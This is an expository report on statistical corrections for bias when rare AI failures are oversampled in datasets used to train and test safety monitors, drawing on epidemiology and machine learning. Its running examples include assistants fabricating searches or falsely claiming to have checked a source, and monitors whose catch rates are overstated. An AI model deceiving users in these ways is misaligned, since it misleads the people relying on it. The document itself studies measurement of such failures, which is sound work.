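# Correcting bias when rare cases are oversampled in training and evaluation data

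## Why rare failures are oversampled and what that distorts

Oversampling rare cases, also called enrichment, means building a dataset in which an uncommon outcome appears far more often than in the population the dataset represents. Epidemiologists do this in case-control studies, where they compare people who have a disease with a chosen number of people who do not. Econometricians call the design choice-based sampling. In machine learning, the usual reason for oversampling is class imbalance, where one class vastly outnumbers the other in the training set. AI developers run into this imbalance whenever they study failures, such as a chatbot harassing a user or pretending to have run a search. In this report, a failure is the rare outcome of interest and a non-failure is any other case.

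Oversampling provides enough failures to study, but makes them look more common than they are. This biases the probabilities a model learns, some of its test scores, and any estimate of how often failures happen. Methods for correcting the bias come from survey statistics, epidemiology and machine learning, and all of them require some knowledge of how the cases were sampled.

### Why a random sample is not enough

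Some failure rates in deployed systems are now public. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai and found severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) measured 63.4 cases of disallowed harassment and 3.7 of self-harm content per 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4.

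If failures make up 1 in 1,000 conversations, a reviewer who draws 2,000 conversations at random should expect two failures, and about 14% of the time will find none (0.999 to the power 2,000 is 0.135). A classifier can learn almost nothing from two failures. If a test set contains only two, the measured share that the classifier catches can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. With 1,000 failures in the test set, a true catch rate of 90% can be estimated with a standard error of about one percentage point.

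Allison (2012) points out in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that the problem is a small number of events (here, failures), not a low percentage of them. A sample of 1,000 with 20 events is a problem, while a sample of 100,000 with 2,000 events is fine, although events make up 2% of both. A large enough random sample would therefore work, but collecting 1,000 failures would mean labelling about a million conversations, nearly all of them without a failure.

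King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, proposed a way around this for political science. Their data held 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, and the pair was at war in only 1,042 (0.34%) of them. They recommended keeping all the wars and a small random share of the peaceful pairs, and estimated that this could save researchers up to 99% of the variable costs of data collection. They reasoned that some cases add more precision than others to a logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of a case's features into a probability. A case with predicted probability p contributes in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.001 when p is 0.001 and 0.16 when p is 0.2. If the model has any explanatory power, the rare cases tend to have higher values of p, so each one adds more precision than another ordinary case would.

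A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion. If a feature of a conversation, such as its length, varies equally widely among failures and non-failures, the variance of the estimated difference between the two class averages is proportional to 1/(number of failures) + 1/(number of non-failures). With 1,000 of each, the sum is 0.002. Adding the other 998,000 non-failures only reduces it to 0.001, which shrinks the standard error by a factor of about 1.4. In the random sample of 2,000 conversations, the sum is about 0.5, so the standard error is about 16 times that of the balanced sample of the same size.

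The case for enrichment is stronger when failures are rarer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model may give only safe responses in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which replays real conversations with a new model before release. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a replay of 1 million. They suggest that future versions skew the sample towards failures and then correct for the bias. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of a defect rate, but one with high variance when defects are rare.

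### A running example

Suppose an AI system has 1,000,000 conversations in deployment, and 1,000 of them are failures. The deployment prevalence, π, is the share of failures in actual use, here 0.001 (0.1%). A developer builds an enriched sample from all 1,000 failures and 1,000 non-failures drawn at random from the other 999,000 conversations. The sample prevalence, ρ, is the share of failures in this sample, here 0.5 (50%).

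Every failure entered the sample, so its inclusion probability was 1. Each non-failure had an inclusion probability of 1,000/999,000, or 1 in 999.

In the example, developers have a complete list of failures, but in practice they seldom do. They have to search for failures with a classifier or hand-picked prompts, and how they search determines which corrections are valid. For now, we assume that selection depends only on the label and is random (or complete) within each class. King and Zeng state the same condition for their corrections.

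### What changes and what does not

Oversampling most obviously distorts the estimated failure rate. Half of the cases in the enriched sample are failures, but that 50% reflects only how many non-failures the developer chose to include, so it gives no information about the true failure rate π.

Failure rates in published safety tests can be far higher than those in ordinary use. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts", real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. On this set, Williams and colleagues list GPT-5.4 as unsafe in 21.0% of harassment cases, about 330 times the 63.4 per 100,000 in ordinary use. OpenAI warns in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that these error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". No single factor converts test rates into deployment rates. The rate for violent content was higher than for sexual content on the hard prompts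 (16.9% against 6.7%) but about eight times lower in deployment (13.7 against 110.2 per 100,000). The simple corrections for class shares do not apply to these prompts, because OpenAI picked them for their difficulty instead of drawing at random within each class.

Oversampling failures distorts some measured scores but not others. Suppose a monitoring tool, run on the enriched sample, flags 900 of the 1,000 failures and 50 of the 1,000 non-failures. Its sensitivity, the share of failures it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of non-failures it does not flag, is 95%. Both carry over to deployment, apart from sampling error, because each is a rate within one class and the developer sampled fairly within each class.

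Accuracy, the share of all cases that the tool gets right, combines both classes, so its value on the enriched sample does not carry over to deployment. The tool's accuracy is 92.5% on the enriched sample and 95.0% in deployment. A useless tool that never flags anything scores 50% on the enriched sample and 99.9% in deployment, so it ranks below the first tool on the sample but above it in deployment. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are failures, changes much more than accuracy. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) cites a real example from mammography data, where a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy and a rule that always predicted the majority class reached 97.68%.

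Their survey covers SMOTE, a popular technique that creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones. It found that an estimated 37% of SMOTE's applications accidentally distort scores by resampling the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test parts, which gives the test part an artificial class mix too.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The distortion of learned probabilities follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use here in terms of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 90% means odds of 9. Let x stand for everything a model sees of a conversation. Then in deployment

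odds of failure given x = [π / (1 − π)] × [frequency of x among failures / frequency of x among non-failures].

The first bracket holds the odds of failure before anyone looks at the conversation. The second, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more typical x is of failures than of non-failures. In the enriched sample, ρ replaces π in the formula, but the likelihood ratio stays the same because random selection within each class does not change what failures or non-failures look like. Machine-learning researchers call this prior shift, label shift or target shift. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines it as a change in the class shares while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

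Dividing one formula by the other removes the likelihood ratio:

deployment odds = sample odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [ρ / (1 − ρ)].

In the running example the factor is (1/999)/1, so enrichment has multiplied every conversation's odds of failure by 999.

Suppose the assistant claims to have checked a source in 9% of failures and 1% of non-failures. In an enriched sample of 1,000 failures and 1,000 non-failures, 90 failures and 10 non-failures contain the claim, so a model that learns the sample well will assign a failure probability of 90%. In deployment, 1,000 failures come with 999,000 non-failures, of which 9,990 contain the claim, so the correct probability is 90/10,080, or 0.89%. Bayes' rule gives the same result. Oversampling multiplied the odds of failure by 999, and dividing the enriched odds of 9 by 999 gives odds of about 0.009.

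### Calibration and discrimination

The model in this example is poorly calibrated, but its discrimination is intact. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if it gives 1,000 conversations a 2% chance of failure each, about 20 of them should fail. Discrimination is how well a model ranks failures above non-failures, whether or not its probabilities are accurate. A standard measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure.

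Suppose two failures get scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two non-failures get 0.7 and 0.1. Three of the four possible pairs of a failure with a non-failure are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Dividing all the odds by 999 changes the failures' scores to 0.0089 and 0.0015 and the non-failures' scores to 0.0023 and 0.0001. The order and the AUC stay the same, so enrichment can ruin calibration without affecting the ranking.

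Experiments mostly support this. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, cites simulations by Van den Goorbergh and colleagues in which logistic regressions fitted to rebalanced data strongly overestimated the probability of the rare class and discriminated no better than those fitted to the original data. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) trained two kinds of tree ensemble on five public datasets, with 1.9 to 70 common cases for every rare one. Liu measured calibration error by sorting the predictions into ten bins and averaging the gap between each bin's mean predicted probability and its observed share of positives. The average error was 0.052 without resampling and 0.186 after random undersampling, which discards common cases until the classes are equal in size. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.850 to 0.839.

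On the most imbalanced dataset, which had only 34 rare cases, undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu blames this mainly on the tiny training sets of about 50 cases, since a random subsample of the same size did about as badly (0.397). But that subsample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a small sample from that of the wrong class mix. Bayes' rule predicts a large error from the class mix alone.

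Other ways of balancing the classes did much less harm in Liu's experiments. Duplicating rare cases until the classes were equal gave an error of 0.064. The formula describes a model that reproduces the odds of its training sample, which tree ensembles do only loosely. The 999-fold shift is therefore expected from a well-fitted logistic regression, but not necessarily from other models.

### Class weights and their two directions

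Instead of adjusting a model's outputs, a developer can make each case count for more or less, in training or in a test average. The importance weight of a case is its frequency in the population of interest divided by its frequency in the sample. Under prior shift only the class matters, which leaves two weights:

- for failures, π/ρ = 0.001/0.5 = 0.002
- for non-failures, (1 − π)/(1 − ρ) = 0.999/0.5 = 1.998

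| | Deployment | Enriched sample | Inclusion probability | Class weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Non-failures | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1/999 | 1.998 | 1,998 |

The weighted counts equal the average counts in a random sample of 2,000. Only the ratio of the weights, 1 to 999, affects which model fits best, and it equals the ratio of the inverse inclusion probabilities. The weights recover the deployment average of any quantity, such as a loss or an error rate, because each class contributes in proportion to its deployment share. Failures make up a share ρ of the sample and carry weight π/ρ, so together they contribute π times their class average, and non-failures contribute (1 − π) times theirs. In the example of the checked source, the 90 failures have a total weight of 0.18 and the 10 non-failures have a total weight of 19.98,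 so the weighted failure share is again 0.18/20.16, or 0.89%.

Many practitioners use class weights for the opposite purpose. A developer who has labels for all million conversations may worry that the 1,000 failures will have too little effect on the model. To make the classes count equally, she sets the population of interest to 50% failures. The same formula then gives a weight of 0.5/0.001 = 500 for each failure and 0.5/0.999, or about 0.5, for each non-failure. These weights are the reciprocals of the earlier ones. They give the failures more influence, but the model's probabilities become less calibrated as they shift towards those it would have learned from the enriched sample.

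Often she could have emphasized the rare failures without weights. For a well-calibrated model, flagging every conversation above 50% on the balanced scale is the same as flagging every one above 0.1% on the deployment scale. Intharah and colleagues therefore want new resampling methods tested against class weighting and a tuned threshold.

The formula cannot reveal which of the two jobs a weight is doing; that depends on the population the developer wants to describe. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, thinned out one class of a balanced set of cat and dog photographs and then shrank the other class's weight by the same factor. If the balanced set is the target, that step undoes the thinning. If cats really were that scarce, it would add emphasis. (Either way it presupposes a model that responds to weights, and large networks that train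 until they fit every example may stop doing so.)

Common built-in weighting options only push the classes toward balance, not toward their deployment rates. The "balanced" option in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, weights each class inversely to its frequency in the sample. On the enriched sample with ρ = 50%, it gives every case a weight of 1 and corrects nothing. On a sample with ρ = 10%, it gives failures a weight of 5 and non-failures about 0.56, which moves the model even further from deployment conditions than enrichment already had.

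## Selection by label, by features or by a classifier's flag

In the running example, dividing the sample odds by 999 gave the right probability only because the developer drew failures and non-failures at random within each class. Developers often instead pick conversations about a risky topic or keep whatever an existing classifier flagged. Even if the resulting dataset has the same share of failures as a class-based sample, it may need a different correction, or no correction may be possible.

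Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, describes each case by its features x, its label y, and a marker s that equals 1 if the case entered the sample. If s depends on neither x nor y, the sample is an ordinary random one. If s depends only on y, the class shares change but the mix of cases within each class does not. If s depends only on x, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each label given the features does not. If s depends on both x and y, the mix of cases within each class and the chance of each label given the features both change. Zadrozny concluded that learning the mapping from features to labels then requires observing the variables that drove the selection.

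The terms for these cases are unhelpful. Statisticians call selection on features "missing at random", although the sample is not random overall. *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) uses "missing at random-class" for selection on the label.

### Selection on the label

In the running example, selection depended only on the label. The odds adjustment used there is called prior correction, and it is valid for any sample drawn at random within each class.

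The condition is easy to break by accident. King and Zeng give the example of a researcher who takes all liver cancer patients from the local hospital and compares them with a random sample of Americans without liver cancer. The patients also differ from the comparison group in seeking health care, finding the right specialist and getting the right tests. The researcher meant to select only on the label, but has also selected on features in the cancer class.

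AI developers run the same risk when they take failures from user complaints and non-failures from general traffic. Suppose paying subscribers have 10% of all conversations and 10% of all failures, but file 60% of the complaints. Subscribers then account for 60% of failures and 10% of non-failures in the dataset. A model trained on it would overestimate the odds of failure in subscribers' conversations sixfold, even after prior correction, because that correction multiplies every conversation's odds by the same number.

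King and Zeng offer two remedies. The researcher can draw the comparison group from people who took the same liver cancer test and turned out healthy, which gives valid results for people who seek such tests but not for everyone. Or the researcher can measure the variables that differ between the groups and include them in the model. Similarly, a developer can take the non-failures from complaints that reviewers dismissed, or record who tends to complain and adjust for it.

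### Selection on features

Suppose the developer suspects that failures are more common in conversations about medication. Of the 1,000,000 conversations in deployment, 20,000 are about medication, and 400 of those are failures (2%). The other 980,000 contain 600 failures (0.06%). The developer labels a random half of the medication conversations and a random 1 in 200 of the others.

| | Deployment | Failures | Sampling rate | Sampled | Failures in sample | Weight | Weighted failures |
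|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 20,000 | 400 | 1/2 | 10,000 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Other | 980,000 | 600 | 1/200 | 4,900 | 3 | 200 | 600 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | | 14,900 | 203 | | 1,000 |

The sample prevalence is 203/14,900, or 1.4%, which is about 14 times the deployment prevalence. But the failure rate among medication conversations is still 2%, in the sample and in deployment alike. Bayes' rule gives the general reason:

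P(y | x, s = 1) = P(y | x) × P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1 | x).

When selection ignores the label, the last two terms are equal and cancel. Machine-learning researchers call this situation covariate shift.

Prior correction would make the predictions worse here. Because prevalence is 1.4% in the sample and 0.1% in deployment, it would multiply all the odds by 0.072, lowering the predicted probability for a medication conversation from 2%, which is correct, to 0.15%.

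Averages do need correcting. The unweighted failure rate of 1.4% is wrong, and so is any sensitivity measured on this sample, because medication accounts for 200 of the sample's 203 failures but only 400 of 1,000 in deployment. Weighting each case by the inverse of its sampling rate restores the right totals. Zadrozny proved more generally that if each case is weighted by the overall selection rate divided by the selection rate for cases with its features, the expected average loss on the sample equals the average loss in deployment. This holds for any classifier and loss function, provided the selection rates are known and above zero for all cases.

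Weighting can make estimates from a finite sample imprecise. In this example, three failures represent 600, and finding four instead of three would raise the estimated total from 1,000 to 1,200. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, warn that reweighting produces large estimation errors when selection is strongly uneven and labelled data are limited.

#### When the learned probabilities do change

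Selecting cases by their features x doesn't change the chance of failure given x, but a particular learning method may not recover that chance. Zadrozny tested four methods on the Adult dataset, a public benchmark, after making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample. With logistic regression, the gap in error rate between the biased and unbiased samples shrank as the training set grew. With naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent within each class, the error on the biased sample rose with more data. With a support vector machine that tolerates some training errors, the gap stayed constant. Zadrozny's analysis had predicted trouble for the decision tree, yet the tree did well, perhaps because the selection distorts where the tree splits but not the class shares in its final branches.

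The good result for logistic regression depends on the model being well specified, meaning it can represent the true relation between features and failure. Zadrozny's illustration used data generated from a logistic curve, which a logistic regression can match exactly. If the true relation has a shape the model cannot represent, the model fits best where the data are densest, so oversampling medication conversations would improve the probabilities there and worsen them elsewhere. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes a related failure, in which a classifier assigns poor probabilities to deployment inputs that were scarce in training.

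The model's inputs must also include everything that influenced the selection. In Zadrozny's medical example, they have to include whatever doctors used to decide who got a treatment, even if that information is irrelevant to side effects. If a developer picks conversations by the user's country and then trains on the text alone, the input x is missing a factor that influenced the selection.

#### Hidden reasons for selection

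Sometimes nobody recorded why cases were selected for labelling. For example, a moderator may escalate conversations on instinct, and only escalated ones get a label. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies this problem. If labelling depended on recorded features x and hidden information U, adjusting for both would remove the bias, but adjusting for x alone does not, even with a larger sample.

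*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) also finds that importance weighting inherently cannot correct for selection on unobserved factors. Its alternative, based on the economist James Heckman's work on surveys, fits one equation for selection and another for the outcome. This correction has to assume that the two-equation structure holds. When selection depends only on observed features, the paper favors weighting because it is simpler.

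Selecting cases by their outcome can be just as damaging if nobody knows how strongly the outcome affects the chance of selection. In an experiment with house prices, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) made houses above a price cutoff 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to be labelled. Every estimator tested was biased, including ordinary estimates from the labelled houses and methods that combine a small labelled set with a model's predictions on a larger unlabelled one. The bias generally grew with the multiplier. The enriched sample of failures is also selected by outcome, but its bias can be corrected because the developer set the selection rate for each class and can put it into the formula.

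#### Telling the two kinds of shift apart

Selection on the label and selection on features both change the failure rate, so a change in that rate alone does not identify the kind of shift. Specialists disagree about how to classify published cases. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, discusses a method for classifiers trained on nearly balanced classes and then used where a few classes dominate. Its inventors called this covariate shift, but Moreo considers it label shift because only the class shares have changed. A developer who trains on an enriched sample faces the same situation and would apply the wrong correction if they misidentified the shift.

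The same sample can fit both selection by label and selection by features, as González and colleagues show with two classes whose features never overlap, so that every input belongs to one class with certainty. Prior correction does no harm here, because multiplying odds of zero or infinity changes nothing. The features of real failures overlap with those of non-failures, so a developer has to know how the cases were chosen.

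### Selection by a classifier's flag

Developers commonly find rare failures by running an existing classifier, the flagger, over deployment traffic and sending what it flags to human reviewers. Suppose the 1,000 failures consist of 500 blatant ones, like open insults, and 500 subtle ones, like a fabricated search that sounds plausible. The flagger catches 90% of the blatant failures and 10% of the subtle ones. The developer then tests a new monitor on the 500 failures that reviewers confirm. The monitor catches 95% of blatant failures and 30% of subtle ones.

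| | Failures in deployment | Flagged and kept | Caught by monitor, of those kept | Weight | Weighted failures | Weighted catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 500 | 450 | 427.5 | 1/0.9 | 500 | 475 |
| Subtle | 500 | 50 | 15 | 1/0.1 | 500 | 150 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 442.5 (88.5%) | | 1,000 | 625 (62.5%) |

The monitor's true sensitivity is 62.5%, but the test measures 88.5% because 90% of the failures in the test set are blatant, compared with only half of those in deployment. The test can also rank monitors incorrectly. Another monitor that catches 80% of both kinds of failure would score 80% on this set, lower than the first, although it would catch 175 more of every 1,000 failures in deployment.

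Prior correction cannot repair this, because selection depended on both the features and the label. A case had to be flagged and also confirmed as a failure. If a developer adds 500 random non-failures and trains on the result, the sample has ρ = 50% and prior correction divides all odds by 999. But blatant failures are 1.8 times as common among the set's failures as they should be, and subtle failures are a fifth as common. After the correction, the odds are still 1.8 times too high for conversations that resemble blatant failures and five times too low for those that resemble subtle ones.

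Weights of 1/0.9 and 1/0.1 recover the true 62.5%, but they depend on two assumptions that can't be checked from the set alone. The first is the flagger's catch rate for each kind of failure, which can't be calculated because the set contains the 450 blatant and 50 subtle failures that were flagged but not the ones the flagger missed. The second is that, within each kind, the flagged failures resemble the unflagged ones. Suppose the monitor relies on the same cues as the flagger, so it catches 30% of the flagged subtle failures but only 10% of the 450 unflagged ones. Its true sensitivity is then 53.5%, but the weighted estimate is still 62.5%.

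Sampling the unflagged conversations removes the need for both assumptions. Suppose the flagger flags 10,000 conversations, 500 of them failures. Reviewers label all the flagged conversations and a random 1 in 10 of the 990,000 unflagged ones. The inclusion probability is then 1 for a flagged case and 0.1 for an unflagged one, whatever kind of failure it is. The unflagged sample should contain about 50 failures, of which the monitor catches 18.25 on average. With a weight of 10, these count as 182.5 catches among 500 failures, and adding the 442.5 flagged catches gives 625 out of 1,000. If the monitor tends to miss the same failures as the flagger, its catch rate will be lower in the unflagged sample than among the flagged cases.

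This design selects on a feature, the flag, as long as the dataset keeps every reviewed case, including the flagged conversations that turned out to be harmless. Replacing those false alarms with non-failures from elsewhere makes the bias uncorrectable again. The design's drawback is that finding those 50 failures takes 99,000 labels.

### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers call the same problem verification bias. The reference test that settles a diagnosis is invasive or expensive, so doctors mostly order it for patients who screened positive on a cheap test.

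Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through a hypothetical screening of 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and specificity is 35/60, or 58%.

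The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, applies the cancer rate among verified patients to the unverified patients with the same scan result:

- abnormal scans: 50/75 of 100 patients, or about 67 cancers
- normal scans: 5/40 of 400 patients, or 50 cancers

The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 350/383, or 91%. Before correction, sensitivity appeared higher than specificity.

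*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that predictive values are free of verification bias if verification depends only on the test result, but not if other patient information influenced who was verified. In the example, 67% of abnormal scans turn out to be cancer both before and after correction. This is the reverse of a case-control study, where sensitivity and specificity carry over and predictive values do not. Begg and Greenes's method needs the same condition. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) states that the chance of verification may depend on observed test results but not directly on whether the patient has the disease.

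The correction can be very unstable. In Cronin and Vickers's example, corrected sensitivity is 77% if two of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans have cancer, 87% if one does, and 100% if none does. They also simulated 5,000 patients, 10% of them diseased, with a true AUC of 0.750. When about 10% of the patients had the reference test, the middle 95% of corrected AUCs ran from 0.577 to 0.860, compared with 0.728 to 0.774 with full verification. The corrected estimates were right on average, but about as imprecise as estimates from a fully verified study 98% smaller. A published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, with no false negatives observed. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one false negative would have lowered it to 70%.

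The flagger example has the same weakness. A reviewer who labels only 990 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations will find no failures about 61% of the time. The corrected estimate of the flagger's sensitivity will then be 100%, although its true sensitivity is 50%.

Day and colleagues' prostate cancer screening trial gave 403 men three tests and offered a biopsy to anyone positive on at least one. Only one man who was negative on all three had a biopsy, which he got because a computer system had spotted a lesion on his scan. Begg and Greenes's rule, applied literally, would assign his biopsy result to the 220 unverified men with three negative tests, so the estimate for them would be either no cancers or 220. Day and colleagues repeat the usual advice to verify a random share of people who screen negative.

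A related error arises when the two groups get different reference tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better test for the positives than for the negatives will overstate both sensitivity and specificity. An AI developer risks this error by sending flagged conversations to trained reviewers and unflagged ones to a language model.

### Zero inclusion probability

Every weighting method divides by an inclusion probability, so that probability cannot be zero. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) names this as a common assumption of the different approaches to selection bias. If the flagger works only in English, and reviewers see only what it flags, a failure in Vietnamese cannot enter the dataset. The data would look the same whether deployment contained 200 such failures or 20,000, so they can't be used to estimate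 the number. A classifier trained on the English failures will still score a Vietnamese conversation, but that score relies on the assumption that failures look alike in both languages.

Score thresholds also create inclusion probabilities of zero, but less visibly. If a flagger flags every conversation that scores above 0.8 and none of the rest are sampled, every lower-scoring conversation has no chance of selection, even if the flagger catches 10% of subtle failures on average. Weighting the caught subtle failures by 1/0.1 treats them as a random sample of all subtle failures, which they are not. Weighting also cannot correct for failures in business customers' conversations if a contract bars the developer from reading them.

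A random sample of 2,000 conversations may contain no Vietnamese failures even when the traffic does. Each failure still had a known chance of selection, and a large enough sample would include some. Even a small random sample of unflagged traffic therefore lets the developer estimate failures that the classifier misses.

### Synthetic and elicited failures

Developers also create failures on purpose, by paying testers to provoke a model or by prompting one language model to write examples of another misbehaving. These cases never occurred in deployment, so they have no inclusion probability to invert into a weight. The same is true of the artificial rare cases that SMOTE creates between real ones.

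Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives an example of how an audit of hard cases can misrepresent a scorer's performance on typical ones. Crayton asked six language models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and had an automatic scorer label whether each answer made an unsupported claim. One audit of 550 answers oversampled difficult cases, and another of 288 took equal numbers from each model and type of prompt. For answers to a neutral follow-up prompt, the scorer's precision was 66.7% in the hard audit and 95.8% in the balanced one, though the second figure is based on only 24 flagged answers.

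Judged against labels from a second language model, the scorer caught 111 of 169 unsupported claims in the hard audit (66%) and 120 of 124 in the balanced one (97%). A different class mix cannot explain this gap, because selection on the label alone would leave sensitivity unchanged, apart from sampling error. Oversampling the hard answers changed what the failures looked like, so neither prior correction nor class weights could convert one result into the other. Crayton chose not to weight the hard set back, because it was built to find failures. The balanced audit describes an equal mixture of six models, and Crayton does not offer it as an estimate for real traffic either.

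Crayton recommends estimating rates from a probability sample with recorded inclusion probabilities and using a separate hard set to discover failures. Elicited failures are still useful for training and for testing whether a monitor can catch a certain kind of failure at all.

Failures from testers can contribute to an estimate indirectly. If a random audit shows that half of real failures are blatant and half are subtle, the developer can weight the testers' failures to match. This assumes that testers' subtle failures are as hard to catch as real ones, which the developer can confirm only with real failures.

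### Checking the route with a random audit

Developers do not always know how their cases were chosen, particularly when they inherit a dataset. González and colleagues caution that the condition behind prior correction, an unchanged distribution of inputs within each class, is hard to fulfil or verify in practice. A small random audit of deployment can at least expose many violations:

1. Draw conversations at random from deployment and label all of them.
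2. Run the same scoring model on the audit and on the enriched sample.
3. Compare the scores of failures in the audit with those of failures in the enriched sample, and do the same for non-failures.
4. Group conversations with similar scores, and compare the share of failures in each group across the two datasets.

If selection depended only on the label, the score distributions in step 3 agree within each class, while the failure shares in step 4 differ by the factor that prior correction predicts. If selection depended only on features that the score fully captures, the failure shares agree, but the score distributions usually do not. If neither pattern appears, selection probably depended on both the label and the features, as it does when only confirmed flags are kept.

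*Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2026) gives the reasoning behind step 3. Under prior shift, any function of the inputs has the same distribution within a given class in both datasets. A clear mismatch in any score within a class therefore rules out selection purely on the label. A match on one score does not prove that selection was purely on the label, because that score may ignore the feature that drove the selection. It helps to repeat the check with a score from a model built differently from the flagger, and with plain features such as conversation length, language and customer type.

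A random audit of 2,000 conversations is large enough to compare non-failures well, but it contains only about two failures, too few to compare. In the flagger example, the developer would need around 16 randomly found failures, or 16,000 labelled conversations, to have about a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap between the measured 88.5% and the true 62.5%. The developer can reduce the amount of labelling by sampling unflagged conversations at a higher rate where a second, different classifier gives high scores, provided that every conversation keeps some known chance of selection and the comparison uses the weights.

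### Corrections by selection route

| Selection route | What stays invariant | Valid correction | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the label, at random within each class | The look of cases within each class, hence sensitivity and specificity | Prior correction or class weights | Failures and non-failures from different sources, as in King and Zeng's hospital example |
| On input features | The chance of failure given those features | None for a well-specified model's probabilities; inverse-probability weights for averages | Selection on something the model cannot see; a model too simple for the data; very uneven rates |
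| By a flag, with all flagged cases and a random share of unflagged ones labelled | The chance of failure given the flag | Inverse-probability weights, or Begg and Greenes's method | Few failures in the unflagged sample; different reference standards for the two groups |
| By a flag, with only confirmed failures kept | Neither of the above | Weights by kind of failure, if outside data give the catch rates | Kinds the flagger never catches; flagged failures that differ from unflagged ones of the same kind |
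| Synthetic or elicited | Nothing guaranteed | None from the set alone; weighting to audited shares of each kind is an approximation | Made-up failures that are easier or harder to catch than real ones |

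## Case-control sampling and logistic regression for rare events

Epidemiologists also select randomly within each class when they run case-control studies. Their cases are all the patients they can find, and their controls are a random selection of people without the disease. Fithian and Hastie (2014) point out in *Local case-control sampling* that researchers then need costly measurements only for the people they selected. In the running example, failures are the cases and non-failures are the controls.

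### Why the odds ratio survives

Researchers cannot use a case-control study to estimate how common a disease is, but they can estimate how strongly the disease is associated with an exposure, such as smoking, if they measure the association with an odds ratio. This is the odds of disease among exposed people divided by the odds among unexposed people. In the earlier example, the assistant claims to have checked a source in 9% of failures and 1% of non-failures.

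| | Failures | Non-failures | Odds of failure | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, with the claim | 90 | 9,990 | 0.00901 | 0.89% |
| Deployment, without it | 910 | 989,010 | 0.00092 | 0.092% |
| Enriched sample, with the claim | 90 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Enriched sample, without it | 910 | 990 | 0.919 | 47.9% |

The relative risk (the risk with the claim divided by the risk without it) is 9.7 in deployment but only 1.9 in the enriched sample. The odds ratio is 9.8 in both, because keeping 1 in 999 non-failures divides both non-failure counts by 999, and the two divisions cancel.

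Failures are so rare in deployment that their odds and risks are nearly equal, so the odds ratio is also a good estimate of the relative risk in deployment. Epidemiologists usually trace this argument to a 1951 paper by the statistician Jerome Cornfield.

### Why only the intercept changes

A logistic regression writes the log-odds of failure as a sum:

log-odds of failure given x = α + βx.

The intercept α sets the baseline, and each slope β is the logarithm of an odds ratio. Enrichment preserves odds ratios, so it should preserve slopes too. Fithian and Hastie derive this from Bayes' rule. Suppose a failure enters the sample with probability a₁ and a non-failure with probability a₀, whatever their features. Then

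sample odds given x = deployment odds given x × a₁/a₀,

and taking logarithms gives

sample log-odds given x = α + ln(a₁/a₀) + βx.

In the table, the slope for the claim is 2.28 (ln 9.8) in both deployment and the enriched sample. The intercept is −6.99 in deployment and −0.08 in the sample, a difference of 6.91, or ln 999. A developer can therefore fit an ordinary logistic regression to the enriched sample and subtract ln(a₁/a₀) from the intercept. This is prior correction again, since subtracting ln 999 from the log-odds divides the odds by 999.

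King and Zeng write the amount to subtract in terms of the two prevalences:

ln[ ((1 − π)/π) × (ρ/(1 − ρ)) ].

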